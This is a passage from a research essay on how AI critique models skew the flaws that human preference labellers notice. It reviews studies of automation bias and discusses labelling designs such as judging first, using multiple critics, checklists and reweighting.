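Researchers could start with the data that Saunders and colleagues released from their summary experiment. The data include the model's comments, the labellers' criticisms and ratings, and the flaw that the writer of each misleading summary planted in it.

A researcher could take the misleading summaries where the model's comments did not mention the planted flaw, and compare how often assisted and unaided labellers found it. Both groups would have read the same summaries, so this would resemble comparing the comment-removed group with the no-critique group. The main difference is that the critic, not an experimenter, left the comment out. The result would therefore apply only to flaws the critic misses, but those matter most in practice.

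There are probably too few data for a precise answer. The published margins of error suggest there were roughly 80 to 100 misleading summaries in each condition. Suppose the model left out the planted flaw in 60 of them, and unaided labellers found 20% of those flaws. The margin of error on the difference between assisted and unaided labellers would be about 14 percentage points either way. A fall from 20% to 12% would be indistinguishable from no change, and only a fall to almost zero would be likely to show up clearly.

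The ratings could give a rough idea of how critiques affect preferences. A researcher could count how often the honest summary was rated higher than the misleading one on the same question, with and without critiques, and check whether this depended on the model mentioning the planted flaw. But nobody had to choose between the two summaries, and different labellers rated them, some of whom would have been stricter than others.

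Capture–recapture could also be applied to the model's comments and the unaided labellers' criticisms of the same summaries. Someone would first have to match the two lists and discard invalid criticisms. The estimates would probably still be too low, because the model may have missed the same kinds of flaws as the labellers it learned from.

The data cannot isolate added detection, because no labeller saw a critique with the comment on a flaw deleted. They also cover only summaries, not code or reasoning. Still, a reanalysis would take little work, and even a rough estimate of how often people find flaws that a critic missed would help researchers decide how large a new experiment needs to be.

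## Ways of collecting labels that may reduce the skew

A team that wants a critic's help without its blind spots could change when labellers see the critique, how the critique presents its gaps, or how many critics contribute to it. The team could also collect human and AI judgements separately, or withhold critiques from some labellers and compare the results. Nearly all the evidence on these practices comes from other tasks, such as reading X-rays and checking facts. Only checklists have come close to being tested on preference labels.

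### Judging first, then seeing the critique

Labellers could compare two answers and record a choice before reading the critique, then revise their choice if needed. This way, the critique could not direct their initial search for flaws or give them a reason to end it early.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested this order with 20 people who had no medical training. They each looked at 1,000 mammograms per session over two sessions, and one in ten contained a cancer. In one session, the software's marks appeared with the image. In the other, people answered first, then saw any marks and answered again.

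People missed 21% of cancers when they answered before seeing the marks and 29% when the marks appeared immediately. The improvement came from images where the mark was in the wrong place. On correctly marked cancers, answering first raised the miss rate from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that people who had already committed to an answer were more willing to dismiss a mark that contradicted it.

The gain may not carry over to labelling. Second looks averaged about half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for first looks, so people were not searching again. Kunar thinks a misplaced mark more likely made them believe they had missed something. Because they only had to report whether there was a cancer, not where, that belief could lead them to the right answer. A comment about A's missing save option gives labellers no such reason to think worse of B. B's date error is more like a cancer on an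 image without marks, and for those cancers the order made no significant difference.

Professional readers seem to be affected too. The readers in the earlier mammography trial examined each film before looking at the marks, yet they noted fewer of the features the software had missed. Kunar also cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people looked at less of the image on their first search if they knew marks would follow.

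Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, give more encouraging evidence. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the highest-carbohydrate ingredient and suggested replacing another one, an error much like a critic's omission.

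In those meals, people working alone found the key ingredient 49% of the time, while people who saw the AI's suggestion at once found it only 8% of the time. The researchers also tried three designs meant to make people think for themselves: deciding before seeing the suggestion, waiting 30 seconds for it, and having to ask for it. People using these designs found the ingredient 27% of the time. The three designs did not differ significantly, so these results don't show that deciding first in particular caused the improvement.

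Across all the meals, people found the key ingredient about as often with these designs (57%) as with immediate suggestions (56%). They must therefore have relied slightly less on the AI when it was right, as Kunar's participants did. They also found the designs more complex.

People who decide first can still benefit from good advice. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles. Those who could answer alone before consulting ChatGPT got 67% right, compared with 49% for those who had its help from the start and 33% for those who had none. The first group also made about twice as much use of ChatGPT as the second. But its advice was always correct, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first protects people from bad advice. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries moved people's ratings more when they came before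 users' reviews than after, which also suggests that a later critique would influence people less.

Even if this practice fully preserved labellers' own search for flaws, the critiques would still help them detect flaws they would otherwise miss. That added detection caused most of the skew in the earlier example with two equally harmful flaws.

The main drawback of having labellers judge each pair twice is the extra time it takes. The form should also make changing a choice as easy as keeping it, because people in the emissions study were less willing to reject a figure when they had to type a correction.

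In return, the team gets two labels for each pair, which makes failure easier to detect. If the first labels catch fewer planted flaws than labels from people who never see critiques, labellers are probably relying on the critic to find flaws for them. The team can also measure how much the critique changes people's labels. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured a similar effect in pathology and found that final estimates were about halfway between people's independent assessments and the AI's advice. The advice had more influence under time pressure. For preference labels, the equivalent measure is how often labellers reverse their first choice for each type of flaw the critique mentions.

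### Warning labellers, and wording the critic's silence

A warning takes almost no effort to add. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) ran three experiments, each with about 40 untrained people reading mammograms that a computer had marked. They told half the participants about the marks' benefits and the other half about their risks.

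A mild warning that incorrect marks could make people miss a cancer had no detectable effect. A stronger warning said that the marks were often wrong and told people to ignore them. People who saw it missed fewer of the cancers that lay outside a misplaced mark when half the images contained a cancer, but about as many as people without it when only one image in ten did. In both cases, they raised fewer false alarms over misplaced marks and missed no more of the correctly marked cancers.

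The warning had no significant effect on how often people found cancers in images without marks. It seems to have made people more sceptical of the software's marks but no better at finding what it missed. A similar warning about a critic might lead labellers to reject more of its invented bugs and still overlook B's date error. The comparison group had been told to use the marks, so some of the difference may come from that instruction.

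A more specific warning might do better. For example, a labeller who reads that the critic rarely comments on dates knows to check them. None of these experiments tested such a warning, and the team would first have to find out what the critic tends to miss.

A critic can also give a message when it finds no problem. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar replaced the marks with a line of text beside the image. In two of their four experiments, the text appeared only when the software suspected a cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, which was "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the software didn't suspect a cancer. People missed more cancers when every image had a message. They missed the fewest when suspected cases had a definite "Cancer Present" and the other images had no text.

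Different people took part in each experiment, and the researchers don't report assigning them at random, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment. The comparison still gives a team good reason not to let a critic add that B "looks correct" or that it found no other problems. If a warning or a change of wording works, labellers should find more of the planted flaws that the critique leaves out. If they only reject more comments, including true ones, the change has made them distrust the critic without making them look for other flaws.

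### Several critics, or a checklist

Another critic helps only if it tends to miss different kinds of flaws. The table extends the same invented example, in which the original critic mentions 80% of missing features and 5% of logic errors. We assume that labellers keep up their own search for flaws and accept 80% of those that at least one critic mentions. We also assume that the critics miss flaws independently.

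| Critics | Missing features noticed | Logic errors noticed | Answer with the logic error wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original critic | 78% | 42% | 68% |
| Original and a similar one | 86% | 45% | 71% |
| Original and one that mentions 10% of missing features and 60% of logic errors | 79% | 70% | 55% |

Adding a similar critic makes the skew slightly worse, because the new critic mostly catches missing features that the original critic overlooked. Adding a critic with the opposite strengths removes most of the skew.

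Running the same model again is the easiest way to get more comments. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that as the number of attempts grows, the share of problems solved by at least one of them rises steeply and then flattens. Using other models may add less variety than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items.

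Those results concern right and wrong answers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) is more relevant to types of flaw. Every AI reviewer it tested was less likely than human reviewers to list a paper's writing quality as a weakness, by 5 to 12 percentage points, so combining all of them would still produce too few comments about writing. Combining reviewers also wouldn't have caught the planted omissions that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test.

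How a team combines critics also matters, because a majority vote would discard a true comment that only one critic makes, whereas a labeller who sees every comment can check it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Showing every comment does make the critique longer and gives the labeller more invented flaws to rule out. *Skywork-Reward-V2* shows that using many models is practical, since its AI raters came from a wide range of developers. But those raters chose between answers themselves instead of writing comments for people, so the project did not test using several critics to help labellers.

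A checklist prompts labellers to look for each type of flaw in both answers, whether or not the critic mentions it. Buçinca and colleagues say that checklists can make people think more carefully, though they did not test one.

A checklist can shift the skew to the flaws it omits. Suppose a checklist helps labellers notice 70% of missing features and 70% of logic errors, but omits security bugs, of which they still notice only 40%. This removes the skew between the two listed flaws, but labellers will prefer an answer with a security bug to one with an equally harmful logic error 65% of the time. If Hosking and colleagues are right about priming, a checklist can also make labellers give more weight to the flaws it lists.

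This is a small problem when the list can be complete, as it nearly was for the court staff reviewing debt cases. But a response to a request for code or advice can go wrong in ways nobody has listed. A final question about any other serious problem would help a little, but it wouldn't give labellers anything specific to look for. The best protection is to list the most harmful problems first, so that any left out are minor or rare.

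If the critic fills in the checklist, it will write "none found" beside many types of flaw, and the mammogram experiments suggest that such messages make people miss more. The closest test on preference labels had this weakness. Shi and colleagues' raters chose between two replies with the help of sub-questions from Gemini, most of them already answered, and were about as accurate as raters without help. A checklist that labellers complete themselves would avoid the false reassurance but take longer. If such a checklist is failing, labellers will tick every box at about the same speed whatever the answers contain, and will report planted flaws of unlisted types less often than before.

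### Keeping human and AI judgements apart

If labellers never see the critic's output, it can't influence them. The team can combine the two judgements afterwards.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) measured what people lose by working without an AI's assessment. About 2,000 participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o gave a probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were actually true.

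| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people alone | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Once the AI handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its view of the rest added only 0.2 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI was uncertain about the remaining statements, so its view gave people little information, and withholding it made almost no difference here.

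People who saw the AI's probability did worse than the AI because they followed it too little. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. In an earlier stage of the experiment, 29% of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true. People also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true, but the researchers estimate that this reduced effort did little harm to accuracy.

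The researchers also calculated that a formula combining each person's rating with the AI's probability would be right 75.3% of the time. The people had already seen the AI's probability when they gave their ratings, so this doesn't test combining independent judgements.

Unlike a probability, a critique can point to a line of code that settles the question, even when the critic's overall verdict is uncertain, so hiding critiques could lose more than 0.2 points. The fact-checkers also gave only one verdict per statement, so the experiment provides no evidence about the balance between types of flaw. The human contribution may also be becoming less valuable. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, they estimated that the best mix of people and AI would barely outperform the AI alone.

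A labeller could record a preference and the flaws behind it while the critic makes its own list of flaws. The two lists may complement each other. *PRISM* (2026) describes a case in which human reviewers and an AI reviewer each contributed 14 valid criticisms of a scientific paper, and the two sets together covered more aspects of the paper than either did alone.

Someone must still decide how much each flaw matters. A second person could do this from the combined list, without knowing which flaws came from the critic. That would prevent them from deferring to the critic as a source, but it would add a third judgement to every pair. If the team used a formula or an AI rater instead, the rule for combining the lists could reintroduce the skew. The warning sign would be if the combined labels differed from people's own labels mostly on the types of flaw the critic rarely mentions.

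### Keeping some labels unassisted

A team could also withhold the critique from a random tenth of pairs and ask all labellers which flaws they noticed. Because the pairs are chosen at random, those with and without critiques should contain the same mix of flaws. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing preference data for distortions caused by labelling conditions, and a team could treat the presence of a critique as one such condition.

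More mentions of missing features would suggest that critiques help labellers detect more flaws, while fewer mentions of logic errors would suggest that labellers are searching less for themselves. The unassisted labels should come from people who never see critiques, because habits formed with an AI can persist after people stop using it.

The comparison needs many labels. Suppose every pair contains logic errors, and labellers notice 40% of them without a critique and 32% with one. Detecting that drop would take about 310 unassisted judgements and nine times as many assisted ones, without allowing for several judgements by the same person. If only one pair in ten contains a logic error, the share of labels that mention one falls from 4% to 3.2%, and the team would need about 4,700 unassisted labels. Planting flaws in some of the answers would reduce the number of labels needed.

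If the team finds a skew, it could reweight the labels so that some count more than others in training. In the example with the original critic, 45 in 100 labellers notice only the missing feature and 9 notice only the logic error. The two flaws are equally harmful, so the labels from those 9 would each have to count about five times to restore an even split. This makes the data noisier, because 1,000 labels weighted this way carry about as much information as 590 that count equally.

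Experts' estimates of how common and how harmful each type of flaw is would be a better target for the weights than the mix of complaints in the unassisted labels. Matching that mix would undo the good a critic does by pointing out false statements that people usually miss.

Even with the right target, reweighting can't account for flaws that nobody noticed. Suppose labellers notice the logic errors that make a program crash but never those that produce plausible but wrong totals. Counting each mention of a logic error five times would make the reward model penalise crashes more heavily, but it would learn nothing about B's date error, because no label records it. The labels from people who missed the error also still count as votes for B, and no weighting scheme can separate them from votes for an answer that deserved to win. To correct them, a person or an automatic test has to find the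 error.
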